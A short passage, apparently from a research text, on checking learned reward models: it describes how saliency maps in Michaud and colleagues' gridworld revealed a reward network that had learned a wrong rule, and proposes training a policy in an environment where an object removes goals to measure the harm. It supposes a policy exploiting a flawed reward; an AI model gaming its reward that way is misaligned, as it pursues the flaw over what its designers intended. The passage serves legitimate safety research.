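Gleave and colleagues note that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including training a policy, gives information only about the transitions it includes. Looking inside the network can suggest which transitions to add. In Michaud and colleagues' gridworld, saliency maps led them to try a picture without a goal block, which a policy in that environment could have produced only by standing on the goal. Their altered pictures confirmed that the network had learned the wrong rule, but could not show how much harm the rule would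 do. Someone could measure that harm by building the environment they only imagined, in which an object removes the goals, and training a policy there.
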